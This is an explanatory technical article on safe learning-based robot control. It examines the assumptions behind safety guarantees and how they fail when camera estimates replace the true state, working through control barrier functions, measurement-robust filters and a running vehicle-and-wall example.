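# Safe learning-based control: the assumptions behind the guarantees and what they cost with cameras and other rich sensors

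## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller assumes

Learning-based control uses data from a machine to improve its controller, or policy, which is the rule that turns measurements into commands such as a motor torque or a brake pressure. Classical control engineering derives this rule from a model, a set of equations for how the machine moves. Models of real robots are never quite right; for example, a payload may be heavier than specified or a floor more slippery than expected. Learning methods use recorded runs to correct the model or the controller itself. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller by trial and error against a numerical score, often starts with no model.

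A physical machine that learns by trial and error can wreck itself or injure someone, so researchers have developed proofs that it stays within limits while it learns. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, sort these guarantees into three levels. At the strictest level, the safety constraint holds at every time step. At the second, it holds with at least a stated probability. At the weakest, the method only discourages violations, for instance by adding a penalty to the objective that the controller minimises. People call all three "safe", so the first thing to find out about a claimed guarantee is its level.

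Proofs at the two stricter levels hold only under certain assumptions, and four are common. The first three are that the controller receives the true state of the machine, that a safe or stabilising controller is already available when learning begins, and that the learned model's error has a known bound. The fourth, which applies when the sensor is a camera or a lidar, is that a single observation is enough to work out the state.

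### The system and its vocabulary

Most of the literature starts from a pair of equations:

x' = f(x, u) + w

y = h(x) + e

Here x is the current state, x' the state one time step later, u the input, w a disturbance, y the observation and e the sensor noise. The function f describes how the machine moves, and h describes what its sensors register in a given state.

The state x consists of the variables that, with the inputs u, determine how the system moves next, such as position and velocity. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) notes that experts usually choose these variables by hand for the task and rarely know their values with certainty once the robot is deployed. The observation is what the sensors deliver at one moment, such as an image or a lidar scan. State feedback computes u from x. Output feedback computes u from observations,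 usually from their whole history, because an earlier image may contain information missing from the current one. Safety depends on x in both cases, since a collision depends on where the vehicle is, regardless of what its camera recorded.

The safe set S contains the states the system is allowed to be in. A vehicle one metre from a wall and driving towards it at full speed may still be in S, but no input can prevent the crash. Proofs therefore use a smaller set Ω inside S that is invariant, meaning that some controller keeps every trajectory that starts in Ω inside Ω for every disturbance in the assumed range. Such a set is hard to find. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026), a paper on safe sets for robot control, still describes safety for general high-dimensional nonlinear systems as an open problem.

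A Lyapunov function V is used to prove stability, much as an invariant set is used to prove safety. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step, so the state must approach the target. Brunke and colleagues require this decrease to be strict. The general definition in *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) requires only that V not increase, which by itself keeps the state near the target without ensuring that it converges there. The two conditions differ only in whether the inequality is strict (< or ≤), so it is worth checking which one a stability claim uses.

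The Lipschitz constant of a function limits how fast its output can change as its input changes. If L is a Lipschitz constant of V, then V(a) and V(b) differ by at most L times the distance between a and b. A proof can therefore extend a conclusion from a checked point to the unchecked points around it.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Once fitted to data, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation at each point, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the data. Many safe-learning methods derive the bound on model error from this standard deviation, which is valid only under further conditions.

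### A vehicle approaching a wall

The running example is a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its state is the distance d to the wall and the speed v. At 3 m/s, with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², it needs v²/(2 × 2) = 9/4 = 2.25 m to stop. If it must also keep a clearance d_min of 1 m, it has to start braking at least 3.25 m from the wall. Work on real robots also uses braking distance. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a method for teams of robots exploring unknown space, includes a braking-distance term so that a robot that discovers a hidden obstacle still has room to stop or swerve.

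For a slow approach a simpler model will do. Suppose the controller commands the speed directly, so that u is the speed and d shrinks at rate u. Let B(d) = d − d_min. This B is a control barrier function (CBF): a function of the state, non-negative on the safe set, whose permitted rate of decrease limits the inputs. The CBF condition is that B may fall no faster than α times its present value, where α is a positive number that the designer picks:

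dB/dt ≥ −α B

Since dB/dt = −u, the condition becomes −u ≥ −α(d − d_min), or

u ≤ α(d − d_min).

The speed limit is α times the remaining gap. If a vehicle always drives at the limit, the gap shrinks as e^(−αt) and never reaches zero. With α = 0.5 per second, the limit is 3 m/s at a distance of 7 m, 1 m/s at 3 m, and zero at 1 m.

The simple model ignores inertia, which is harmless as long as the brakes can produce the deceleration the limit requires. Along the limit, the vehicle decelerates at α times u, which is 1.5 m/s² at 3 m/s, and the brakes can deliver 2 m/s². If a designer doubled α to get there sooner, the required deceleration at that speed would be 3 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The formula would still appear to prove safety, but the model behind it would no longer describe the vehicle.

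At higher speeds the barrier function must include the braking distance v²/4, which gives B(d, v) = d − d_min − v²/4. Under full braking, the distance d and the term v²/4 both fall at rate v, so B stays constant. Full braking therefore keeps the vehicle in the set where B ≥ 0, which makes that set invariant.

### The four assumptions, stated formally

1. True state. At every step the controller receives x, and computes u = π(x).
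2. Starting controller. Before learning begins there is a known controller π₀ and a known set Ω inside S such that f(x, π₀(x)) + w lies in Ω for every x in Ω and every admissible w. In the version for stability, π₀ comes with a Lyapunov function instead of the set.
3. Model error bound. There is a learned model f̂ and a known function b such that the next state x' lies within b(x, u) of f̂(x, u), for all states and inputs in the operating region. In the probabilistic version this holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
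4. Invertible observation. There is a known function g with g(h(x)) = x for all x in the operating region, so that two different states never produce the same observation. A weaker version asks this only for a named part of the state.

Authors often state several of these assumptions in one line. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) assumes a perfect observer h\* and a controller g\* for which f(x, g\*(h\*(x))) stays in a safe invariant set R whenever x is in R. This requires both a perfect reading of whatever the controller needs from the state and a controller that is safe when given that reading. According to the same paper, designs that build the observer and the controller in two stages commonly assume an observer that is at least correct in the long run.

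With sensor noise e in the observation, g(y) is no longer exactly x. If g has Lipschitz constant L_g, the error is at most L_g times the size of e, so a very steep inverse is of little use. For example, two distances that produce almost identical images can be told apart in the noise-free case, but not with a noisy camera.

### Where a proof uses them

Many safe-learning methods can be reduced to a filter. A learned policy proposes an input, the filter tests it, and a backup controller takes over if the input fails the test. Let Ω be the set where B(x) ≥ 0, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of B. The filter accepts the input u if B(f̂(x, u)) − L·b(x, u) ≥ 0. The claim is that the state never leaves Ω, whatever the learned policy proposes.

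1. At time zero the state lies in Ω. (Starting controller: Ω is the set that comes with π₀.)
2. Suppose that x lies in Ω at some later step. The filter takes the observation y and computes g(y) = x. (Invertible observation.)
3. It evaluates the test at x, the very point from which the machine is about to move. (True state.)
4. If u passes, x' lies within b(x, u) of f̂(x, u), hence B(x') ≥ B(f̂(x, u)) − L·b(x, u) ≥ 0. (Model error bound.)
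5. If u fails, the filter applies π₀(x), and x' lies in Ω. (Starting controller.)
6. In both cases x' lies in Ω, and the argument starts again from line 2.

This argument does not depend on learning. More data make b smaller, so the filter passes more of the learned policy's proposals and performance improves, but safety during the first run depends on π₀ and a valid b. Line 2 and invertibility are unnecessary if an external instrument supplies x, but if the robot has only a camera, line 3 can be established only through line 2.

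In the wall example, π₀ is full braking. If the floor is wet and the brakes give 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, the stopping distance from 3 m/s rises from 2.25 m to 3 m. A vehicle that starts braking at 3.25 m then stops 0.25 m from the wall, well inside the clearance. Lines 4 and 5 both fail here because the invariance of Ω was itself computed with the wrong model. Or suppose that a perception system reads every distance half a metre too long during the slow approach. The rule u ≤ α(d − d_min) then brings the vehicle towards a computed distance of 1 m but a true distance of 0.5 m. The logged value of B stays positive throughout because it is computed from the same wrong estimate, so an engineer reading the log would think the run was safe.

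Tube-based model predictive control has the same structure. Model predictive control solves an optimisation problem at each step to plan a short sequence of inputs, applies the first input and plans again. In the tube version, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the planner works with an idealised state x̄, and a known stabilising controller with gain K adds a correction K(x − x̄) that keeps the true state x within a region around the plan, called the tube. The planner tightens the constraints by the size of the tube. The correction uses the true state, K is the starting controller, and the size of the tube comes from a known set of possible model errors.

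*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) presents three ways to learn the same kind of barrier function. One uses ordinary reinforcement learning and assumes nothing, but it has no formal guarantee, and its learning error may in principle be unbounded. The other two come with proofs, but one requires a safe control policy in advance and the other requires a valid control barrier function. The need for such assumptions predates neural network controllers. *Robust Model-Free Learning and Control without Prior Knowledge* (2020) observes that even for a linear system with full state feedback, nearly all available approaches need prior assumptions, most often bounds on the disturbance, the noise or the system matrix.

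The form of the bound is usually explicit, but the user has to make sure that the bound holds. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Koller and colleagues, splits the dynamics into a known prior model and an unknown error, assumes both are Lipschitz continuous, and relies on a given safe controller so that the system can gather its first data while the model is still poor. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that the guarantees of CBF methods with bounded disturbances depend on specifying the bound correctly. Neural Lander, a 2019 method, adds a neural network to a quadrotor model to capture the air cushion near the ground. Its proof shows that the quadrotor converges to a small ball around the target, with a size proportional to the network's largest prediction error. El Mabsout calls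 the assumption that this error is bounded the method's strongest, since the network has to be accurate on inputs that were absent from its training data.

### From the laboratory to the camera

In a typical flight laboratory these assumptions are reasonable. Motion-capture cameras track reflective markers on the robot and report its position many times a second, precisely enough for the software to obtain velocity from successive readings. The observation is then close to the state itself, so h is nearly the identity. A hand-tuned hover controller is available before learning begins. The state vector is short and the room is small, so a few minutes of flight can cover most of the conditions the robot will meet, and a bound fitted to that data has a fair chance of holding.

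The benchmark in Brunke and colleagues' review shows how little data a learned controller can need to respect a constraint when the state is available. In a 2021 simulation, they gave a quadrotor controller a model with mass and moment of inertia at 150% of the true values. The controller that used only this model soon broke the position constraint. A second controller corrected the model with a Gaussian process, whose settings came from 800 state-input pairs, or 80 seconds of data. It kept clear of the constraint by a margin proportional to its 95% confidence interval. All 800 samples contained the state, read directly from the simulator. Much of the field works under such conditions. The review found that methods that learn uncertain dynamics were mostly demonstrated on abstract numerical examples, and other methods mostly in simulation.

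Each assumption changes in nature when an onboard camera replaces motion capture. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) deals with observations that have 10⁵ or more entries. Its simulated tasks use images of at least 512 × 512 pixels (786,432 numbers with three colour channels) to control a car with four state variables and a quadrotor with ten.

The system is no longer given the true state and has to extract it from the image. This takes time, so Leeman and colleagues write their sensor equation so that each observation describes the state one step earlier. At 3 m/s and ten images a second, one step is 0.3 m of travel.

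An observation function can fail to be invertible even when each image has many pixels. A blank white wall that fills the frame can look the same from two metres as from three, and a single sharp photograph does not show speed. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), a study of image-controlled systems, notes that the observation function may not be invertible when the controller has only one image, and that a series of past observations carries the speed and direction of motion. Whether a sequence determines the state is a separate question, called observability.

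The methods that bound model error for two or four variables do not work over pixel space. Suppose a method checks its condition on a grid with ten intervals per dimension. The wall example has 100 cells and a four-state car has 10,000, but an image with 10⁵ entries has 10 to the power of 100,000. The Lipschitz argument, which makes it unnecessary to check every point, also helps less because images do not change smoothly with position. When the edge of a dark doorway crosses a pixel, a movement of a few millimetres can switch the pixel from dark to bright. The proof therefore has to use the short state vector or some other short summary of the image, and the error in obtaining it from the image needs its own bound. Leeman and colleagues compress each image into a short vector and treat what the compression loses as a bounded disturbance. Their constraints hold under error bounds that they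 calibrated empirically, and they tested the method in simulation and on a small ground robot.

The starting controller is affected least in the wall example, because full braking needs no observation, although deciding when to brake does. A quadrotor has no equally simple fallback. Its hover controller from the motion-capture room takes position and velocity as input, so it is useless outside that room until something else supplies them.

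### How common is direct access to the state?

In a review that first appeared in August 2021, Brunke and colleagues write, among their open challenges, that "the majority of safe learning control approaches assume direct access" to possibly noisy measurements of the state and do not address state estimation. They give images as an example of sensor output that does not provide the state.

The sentence is a judgment by experts who had read the literature, but they did not back it with a count. Their table classifies the reviewed methods by type of model, safety properties, robustness and task, but not by sensing. The review also makes the same assumption and leaves perception and estimation out of its scope, which will have biased its selection of methods. Still, other authors made the same observation at the time. Mahmud, Abudia and colleagues (2021), in *Safety aware model-based reinforcement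 learning for optimal control*, wrote that existing barrier-based safe learning methods relied on full state feedback, and developed an output-feedback method in response.

El Mabsout's survey is dated September 2022, so it doesn't cover work up to 2025. It also focuses more on model error than on sensing. In its running example, an oven's controller reads the temperature, which is the entire state. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), a survey by Dawson, Gao and Fan, is more useful on sensing. It describes early work that first converts observations into state estimates with bounded error, and a few proofs of concept that define the safety certificate directly on the observations. The second approach has to predict the next observation. A simple formula can approximate the next lidar scan, but predicting the next image would require a generative model, and Dawson, Gao and Fan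 thought the errors of such models needed more work.

The most recent review, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), shares an author with the 2021 review. Its abstract divides the field into notions of stability and safety, learned dynamics models, and policies learned directly from data, and does not list state estimation as a theme. An abstract is weak evidence, but this one gives little sign that output feedback has become dominant.

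*Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) states that classical CBF filters implicitly assume full perception of the environment, which in the wall example means that the controller has the positions of both the wall and the vehicle. In April 2026, Leeman and colleagues reviewed work on control from images and found that it typically lacks end-to-end guarantees, assumes that the state can be reconstructed, or cannot handle robust constraints under nonlinear dynamics. Some work does address uncertain state estimates. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) cites several papers on barrier functions for this case, including two from 2025.

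The 2021 judgement therefore probably still holds for the field as a whole, though nobody seems to have counted. Newer work words the assumption differently. For example, *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) treats the true state as unknown, but assumes an estimate x̂ and a known bound on |x̂ − x|. This is an improvement because a proof can widen its margins by a known amount. With a camera, however, most of the difficulty is now in establishing the bound. The paper suggests that it can come from known properties of the estimator or from verification tools, and a reader who uses a neural network to process the camera images will want to know which applies.

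## Checking whether the method needs the true state

Every safety proof contains the true state x, but a method needs x from the sensors only if the controller computes with it while the machine runs. One can check this by listing every function evaluated at each step by the formula or optimisation problem that produces the control input, and seeing whether x appears in any of them.

### Where x enters

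Most papers on CBFs assume control-affine dynamics, in which the input enters linearly:

dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u

By the chain rule, dB/dt = p(x) + q(x)u. Here p(x) is the rate at which the barrier function B changes when the input is zero, and q(x) is the extra rate per unit of input. The CBF condition then becomes

p(x) + q(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0.

The filter evaluates p, q and B at every step, so x enters in three places.

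A Lyapunov argument is similar but depends less on the true state. It shows that under the controller π the function V falls at a rate of at least W(x), where W is positive away from the target. The controller never computes V or W, so at run time it uses the state only to evaluate π(x). If it uses an estimate x̂ instead, dV/dt gains the term ∇V(x)·G(x)(π(x̂) − π(x)). If π has Lipschitz constant L_π, then π(x̂) and π(x) differ by at most L_π|x̂ − x|. Close to the target, W shrinks towards zero but the added term may not, so the proof shows convergence only to a region around the target.

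Tube-based model predictive control uses the true state x in its correction K(x − x̄), where x̄ is the planned state. Replacing x with an estimate x̂ gives K(x̂ − x̄) = K(x − x̄) + K(x̂ − x), and the last term acts as an additional disturbance. If, in one dimension, the correction halves the deviation from the plan at each step and disturbances add at most 0.1 m per step, the tube radius r satisfies r = 0.5r + 0.1, so r is 0.2 m. If estimation error adds up to another 0.05 m per step, the radius grows to 0.3 m. A planner that still tightens its constraints by 0.2 m will run without any warning, but the theorem no longer applies.

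### Substituting an estimate in the wall example

Suppose the slow approach uses α = 1 per second and d_min = 1 m, and the estimate d̂ is always 0.3 m larger than the true distance d. The filter then allows u ≤ d̂ − 1, which equals d − 0.7. A vehicle that drives at this limit settles at 0.7 m, inside the forbidden zone. If it starts from 2.7 m, its initial speed is 2 m/s, and following the limit at this α requires it to brake at 2 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. It crosses the 1 m line after about 1.9 seconds, moving at 0.3 m/s.

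A smaller α doesn't help, because it multiplies a gap that is still wrong by 0.3 m. The vehicle approaches more slowly but settles at the same place. Subtracting a known error bound ε from the estimate does help, and the constraint becomes u ≤ α(d̂ − ε − d_min). With ε = 0.3 m, the vehicle settles at 1 m if the estimate is 0.3 m too large and at 1.6 m if it is 0.3 m too small. The designer has to accept up to 2ε of extra distance because the sign of the error is unknown.

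### Certainty equivalence and the separation principle

Engineers routinely put estimates into controllers designed for the true state, and for one class of problems this is provably optimal. In these problems, the dynamics and the sensor are linear, x' = Ax + Du + w and y = Cx + e, the noise is Gaussian, and the aim is to minimise the average of a quadratic cost such as x² + u². The best controller is then u = Kx̂, where K is the gain that would be best if the controller received the true state, and x̂ is the mean of the state given all observations so far, which a Kalman filter computes. Certainty equivalence means that the best controller uses this estimate as if it were the true state. By the separation principle, engineers can therefore design K without knowing the noise and the filter without knowing the cost.

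This works for two reasons. First, the estimator receives the input and adds the same Du to its prediction as the machine adds to its state, so the input cancels out of the error x − x̂ and cannot make the estimate better or worse. Second, the average of x² in the quadratic cost equals the average of x̂² plus the variance of the error. The input does not affect that variance, so minimising the cost of x̂ also minimises the cost of x.

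A hard constraint breaks the separation between estimation and control. Suppose the vehicle must stay at least 1 m from the wall and its estimated distance is 1.2 m. With a quadratic cost, the best input is the same whether the standard deviation of the error is 0.05 m or 0.3 m. But to respect the constraint with 95% probability, the estimated distance must be at least 1.08 m in the first case and 1.49 m in the second, so the controller needs the size of the error as well as the estimate. Gaussian noise also has no largest value, so guaranteeing the constraint with certainty requires a bounded description of the error. For linear systems with bounded noise, part of the separation survives because the error still doesn't depend on the input. A designer can therefore bound the error first and tighten the constraints afterwards.

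With nonlinear dynamics, even this order of work can fail. The estimator predicts with F(x̂) while the machine moves according to F(x), and the difference depends on the machine's state, and therefore on earlier inputs. Inputs can also affect what is measured. For example, a robot that turns its camera away from a wall can no longer measure its distance to the wall. The best controller may therefore have to act partly to improve its measurements, which no gain designed for the true state would do. Combining a stabilising controller with a convergent observer can also produce an unstable system, because the state can diverge before the estimate becomes accurate.

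The linear result also assumes that A, D and C are exactly right, which is a problem when the model is learned. John Doyle showed in 1978 that the combined controller has no guaranteed tolerance to errors in them.

### Measurement-robust control barrier functions

Since certainty equivalence can't justify a safety filter, the filter's inequality has to include the estimation error. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) shows how to include it. The paper assumes that an ideal inverse from observation to state exists, and that the learned inverse gives an estimate x̂ within a known distance ε of the true state x, where ε may vary with the observation.

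Write c(x, u) for p(x) + q(x)u + αB(x). Safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0, but the filter can only compute c(x̂, u). If p, q and B have Lipschitz constants L_p, L_q and L_B, then

- p(x) differs from p(x̂) by at most L_p ε,
- q(x)u differs from q(x̂)u by at most L_q ε|u|,
- αB(x) differs from αB(x̂) by at most αL_B ε.

The worst case is that all of these reduce c at once. The filter is therefore safe if it accepts only inputs with

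p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + αB(x̂) − ε(L_p + αL_B) − εL_q|u| ≥ 0.

A function B is a measurement-robust CBF if there is always an input that satisfies this inequality strictly. When ε = 0, it is an ordinary CBF. For the slow approach, p is zero and q is −1 everywhere, so L_p and L_q are zero. L_B is 1, and the inequality reduces to the earlier rule u ≤ α(d̂ − ε − d_min).

The last term grows with the input because an error in the estimated state also makes the controller mispredict the input's effect. For example, steering moves a car away from an obstacle only if the car's heading is roughly what the controller assumes. If it isn't, a harder turn is more dangerous.

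This term also changes the type of optimisation problem. An ordinary CBF filter looks for the input closest to the one that the learned policy proposes, subject to an inequality that is linear in u, which makes it a quadratic program. The robust inequality has the form

εL_q|u| ≤ q(x̂)u + p(x̂) + αB(x̂) − ε(L_p + αL_B).

The length of a vector must not exceed a linear expression. This is a second-order cone constraint, named for the cone formed by the pairs (z, t) with |z| ≤ t. It is still convex, and standard solvers handle it quickly enough for real-time control. With a single input, it becomes two linear inequalities, one for each sign of u.

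### When no input passes the test

Suppose the input has no limits and points in the most helpful direction. Each unit of it then adds |q(x̂)| to the left side of the robust inequality and costs εL_q. If |q(x̂)| is larger than εL_q, a large enough input will pass. Otherwise every input makes matters worse or leaves them as they were, so u = 0 is the best choice, and it passes only if p(x̂) + αB(x̂) is at least ε(L_p + αL_B). For B to be a measurement-robust CBF the error must satisfy

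ε < max{ |q(x̂)|/L_q , (p(x̂) + αB(x̂))/(L_p + αL_B) }

at every estimate that a safe state can produce. A designer usually wants to check this before deployment, over true states. Dean and colleagues show that it is enough to evaluate the same expression at x and halve it, since moving from x to x̂ can use up another εL_q or ε(L_p + αL_B).

With limited brakes, the problem appears much earlier. The barrier for higher speeds is B(d, v) = d − 1 − v²/4, with acceleration as the input. Then p = −v and q = −v/2, so L_p = 1 and L_q = 0.5. For speeds up to 3 m/s, L_B is about 1.8. Let α be 1 per second and ε be 0.1, counting a metre and a metre per second as equal, as the usual vector norm does. Under full braking at 2 m/s², c(x̂, u) equals B(x̂), and the margin is 3.8ε, or 0.38. No available input passes when the estimated B is below 0.38 m and the estimated speed is above 0.1 m/s.

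Yet the vehicle may be in no danger. Under full braking, the v in p and the v in q cancel, so B stays constant, but the Lipschitz bounds are applied to p and q separately and don't account for this cancellation. An infeasible filter therefore means that this inequality can't certify any input, though some inputs may still be safe. A backup controller such as full braking remains the sensible response.

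Software often handles infeasibility by adding a slack variable, which lets the optimiser violate the constraint at a large penalty. Dean and colleagues point out that the relaxed filter does not necessarily enforce safety. Their safety theorem also requires a locally Lipschitz controller, a property they prove for the relaxed filter but leave open for the strict one, which keeps the hard constraint. Checking the code for a slack variable therefore helps in judging a claimed guarantee.

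The Lipschitz constants are also worth checking. In their 2020 simulation of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, Dean and colleagues estimated these constants from the steepest slope between neighbouring points on a grid, which can underestimate the true values. The simulated vehicle estimated its position and pitch from images, and the robust filter, set to ε = 0.2, kept it safe where the ordinary filter did not. The largest error during the safe run was 0.201, slightly above ε, so the theorem does not cover the whole run.

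### The Segway with a stereo camera

*Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) reported the first test on hardware. The team drove a modified Segway at its top speed of 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin. The Segway's state consists of position, forward velocity, pitch and pitch rate.

The line alone doesn't give a usable barrier function. A balancing vehicle must lean back before it can slow down, and to lean back it must first drive its wheels forward. Close to the line it may have no room for this. Cosner and colleagues therefore used a backup controller that brings the Segway upright, together with a small set of states in which this controller is known to work. At each step the filter simulates the backup controller for one second from the estimated state. A state counts as safe if the simulated Segway stays behind the line and ends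 in the small set. The filter applies the robust inequality at several moments along this simulated path and at its end.

Position came from an Intel RealSense T265 stereo camera, whose software combines images with inertial measurements. The other three variables came from wheel encoders and an inertial sensor, which were accurate enough that the researchers ignored their errors. They compared the camera's position estimates with motion capture and chose ε = 0.4 m as an upper bound on the error. Outdoors, they used the wheel encoders as the reference because these had closely matched motion capture over short distances.

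With the ordinary filter, the true position crossed the line after 6.7 seconds while the estimated position stayed behind it. With the robust filter, both stayed behind it. An earlier simulation with a constant error of 0.4 m had the same outcome, except that the crossing came after 3 seconds. The robust filter's optimisation problem is harder, with five decision variables, four linear constraints and six cone constraints, but the filter still ran at 250 Hz on the vehicle's own computer.

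The experiment clearly demonstrates the failure and the remedy, but it is one comparison at one speed, with one of four state variables taken from the camera. The T265 also builds its estimate from a history of images, whereas the theorem describes x̂ as a function of the current observation. This mismatch can probably be fixed, because the safety inequality requires only that the 0.4 m bound hold at each moment. However, the experiment does not show that a single image would have been enough.

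### A filter that does not contain the error bound

A measurement-robust filter can't run until someone has supplied ε, and if the real error is larger, its theorem promises nothing. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a different margin. In its simplest form, their robust CBF condition is

p(x̂) + q(x̂)u + αB(x̂) ≥ γ₁|q(x̂)| + γ₂|q(x̂)|²,

where the designer picks the positive gains γ₁ and γ₂. The error bound doesn't appear. If the inputs have no limits, every ordinary CBF also satisfies the requirements for this stronger condition, which is not true of the measurement-robust version.

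The proof treats the measurement error as an input error, since applying π(x̂) has the same effect as applying π(x) and adding a disturbance π(x̂) − π(x). If D is the largest size of this disturbance, the disturbance can reduce dB/dt by at most |q(x)|D. When D is no larger than γ₁, the term γ₁|q(x)| offsets this reduction and the original safe set stays invariant. When D is larger, the quadratic term limits the remaining reduction to (D − γ₁)²/(4γ₂), so B can fall below zero, but no lower than −(D − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂), a bound that moves away from zero gradually as D increases beyond γ₁.

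In the slow approach, q has size 1, and the rule becomes u ≤ α(d̂ − d_min) − (γ₁ + γ₂). Suppose α = 1 per second and the estimate is 0.3 m too large. The vehicle then comes to rest at exactly 1 m if the gains γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 0.3 m/s, and at 0.8 m if they add up to 0.1 m/s.

One would expect larger gains to tolerate larger errors, but this holds only up to a point. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L_π, an estimation error of ε produces an input error of up to L_π ε, so the original safe set is certain to stay invariant only for

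ε ≤ γ₁/L_π.

The gains also affect L_π. When the constraint is active, the input that the filter computes contains the terms γ₁q/|q| and γ₂q. The second term changes with the state at a rate of up to γ₂L_q, and the direction q/|q| can change abruptly where q is small. High gains therefore make the controller more sensitive to the state, so a small measurement error produces a large input error. For example, if γ₁ = 1 and L_π = 2 + 3γ₂, the tolerated error is 0.2 for γ₂ = 1 but only about 0.06 for γ₂ = 5. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend starting with small gains and raising them until robustness and sensitivity are in balance. The wall example doesn't have this problem because its q is constant.

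The simulations used artificial errors chosen so that the estimate always lay deeper inside the safe set than the true state. In one, a wheeled robot had to stay in a corridor while following a path that partly left it. With an ordinary CBF, the robot violated the constraint at an error level of 0.1. The robust CBF kept it inside for errors up to a threshold that depended on the gains, but with both gains at 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor and did not follow the path. In another, a simulated Segway with an error level of 0.2 left its safe set with the ordinary CBF and stayed in it with the robust one. A third simulation started a simple one-variable system slightly outside its safe set. Beyond a certain error, the state grew without limit under the older measurement-robust controller but stayed bounded under the robust CBF. This comparison is a little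 unfair to the measurement-robust controller, because its guarantees only cover starts inside the set.

A designer can build and run this filter without a bound on the estimation error |x̂ − x|, but needs one to state that the vehicle stays in the original safe set, or how far it may leave it. The guarantee that a suitable function exists no longer holds once the inputs have limits, as they do on every real machine. The simulations involve no camera, so the 2021 Segway experiment remains the better evidence for hardware.

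### Learning a controller together with a state estimator

The filters above accept estimates from any source. Mahmud and colleagues instead design the estimator as part of a reinforcement learning method and prove properties of the whole system. Their systems have the form

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = f₂(x) + g₂(x)u,

which control engineers call Brunovsky canonical form. The sensors measure x₁, typically positions, and the estimator reconstructs x₂, the corresponding velocities. The functions f₂ and g₂ must be known. The vehicle at the wall belongs to this class, with its distance measured and its speed inferred.

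The safety constraints require each state variable to stay between a negative lower limit and a positive upper limit. The method uses a logarithmic formula to map each interval to the whole real line. For limits of −1 and 1, the value 0.9 maps to 2.9, 0.99 maps to 5.3, and the limits lie at infinity. If the mapped variables stay bounded, the original ones can't reach their limits. The learner therefore works on an unconstrained problem, and it uses the model to train on states the machine has not visited.

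Differentiating the measured distance would also give the speed, but it amplifies noise. Mahmud and colleagues instead run a copy of the model alongside the machine and correct it by the difference between measured and predicted x₁, computed in the stretched variables. In the proof, the derivative of the Lyapunov function contains a term for the estimation error, a term for the error in the learned controller, and a product of the two. A poor estimate therefore does more harm while the controller is still poorly trained. Because of this coupling, the separation principle fails, and a single proof has to cover the estimator and learner together, with gains large enough for both.

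The result is local, so it covers only trajectories that start close enough to the target. These respect the limits on the way and end up in a bounded region around the target, provided that a condition on the practice states holds. The user can check that condition only during operation. The equations also treat the measured x₁ as exact, so the theorem doesn't cover a camera that reports distance with an error of 0.3 m, even though the speed is properly estimated. Limits on separate variables can't express a braking distance, because the permitted speed then depends on the distance.

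*Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It covers control-affine systems whose measurements are a linear function of the state, estimates unknown model parameters as well as the state, and combines these estimates with robustified CBFs. It also identifies a limitation of an earlier output-feedback method, which recovered the state using a pseudoinverse of the measurement matrix. That only works if there are at least as many measurements as state variables, so the earlier method needed something close to full state measurement. The 2025 method would still need a perception map to process camera images first, because an image is not a linear function of position.

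### Many state variables are a different problem

A method that can handle a very large state may still not work with cameras, even though images are also large. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with controllers that have a built-in CBF filter, trained to fly up to 100 simulated quadcopters past obstacles. Each quadcopter has 12 state variables and four inputs, so the largest system has 1,200 state variables and 400 inputs. According to the paper, earlier methods of this kind typically handled at most 16 state variables.

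Training a neural network through a filter requires working out how the filter's output changes with the network's parameters at every time step of every practice flight. The exact calculation involves solving a large system of linear equations each time. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the filter's optimisation problem into simple repeated steps and replacing the matrix inverse in the derivative with the identity matrix. They prove that this approximate training still converges under certain technical conditions. For 100 quadcopters, their method used at most 1.6 GB of main memory, compared with 33 GB for a standard differentiable solver. The standard solver also needed more than the 16 GB available on the graphics card.

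Both the network and the filter receive the true state. The check from the beginning of this section shows that the method needs it, because the filter evaluates its constraint at the true state and the model has no observation equation. Faster computation would not remove this need. The vehicle at the wall has only two state variables, but a controller with unlimited computing power would still stop it in the wrong place if its distance estimate were 0.3 m too large.

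The two difficulties do occur together when the controller of a large system uses state estimates. If each of 1,200 variables has an error of 0.01, the error of the whole state vector has length 0.01 × √1200, or about 0.35. A measurement-robust filter that used 0.35 as ε would be needlessly cautious. A barrier between one quadcopter and one obstacle depends on only 12 of the variables, for which the error is about 0.035. The designer should therefore bound the error separately for each constraint.

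## Finding a safe controller to start from

A robot has to move to produce the data from which it learns. Some machines can do this at little risk: the vehicle at the wall stands still until someone drives it. A balancing vehicle, however, falls over when nobody controls it. A simple model of such a machine is

x' = 1.2x + u,

where x is the deviation from upright. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% per step and is 38 times as large after 20 steps. At ten steps a second, 1 cm becomes 38 cm in two seconds. A learner that begins with random inputs has to find out how to balance within that time, or someone has to pick the machine up and start again.

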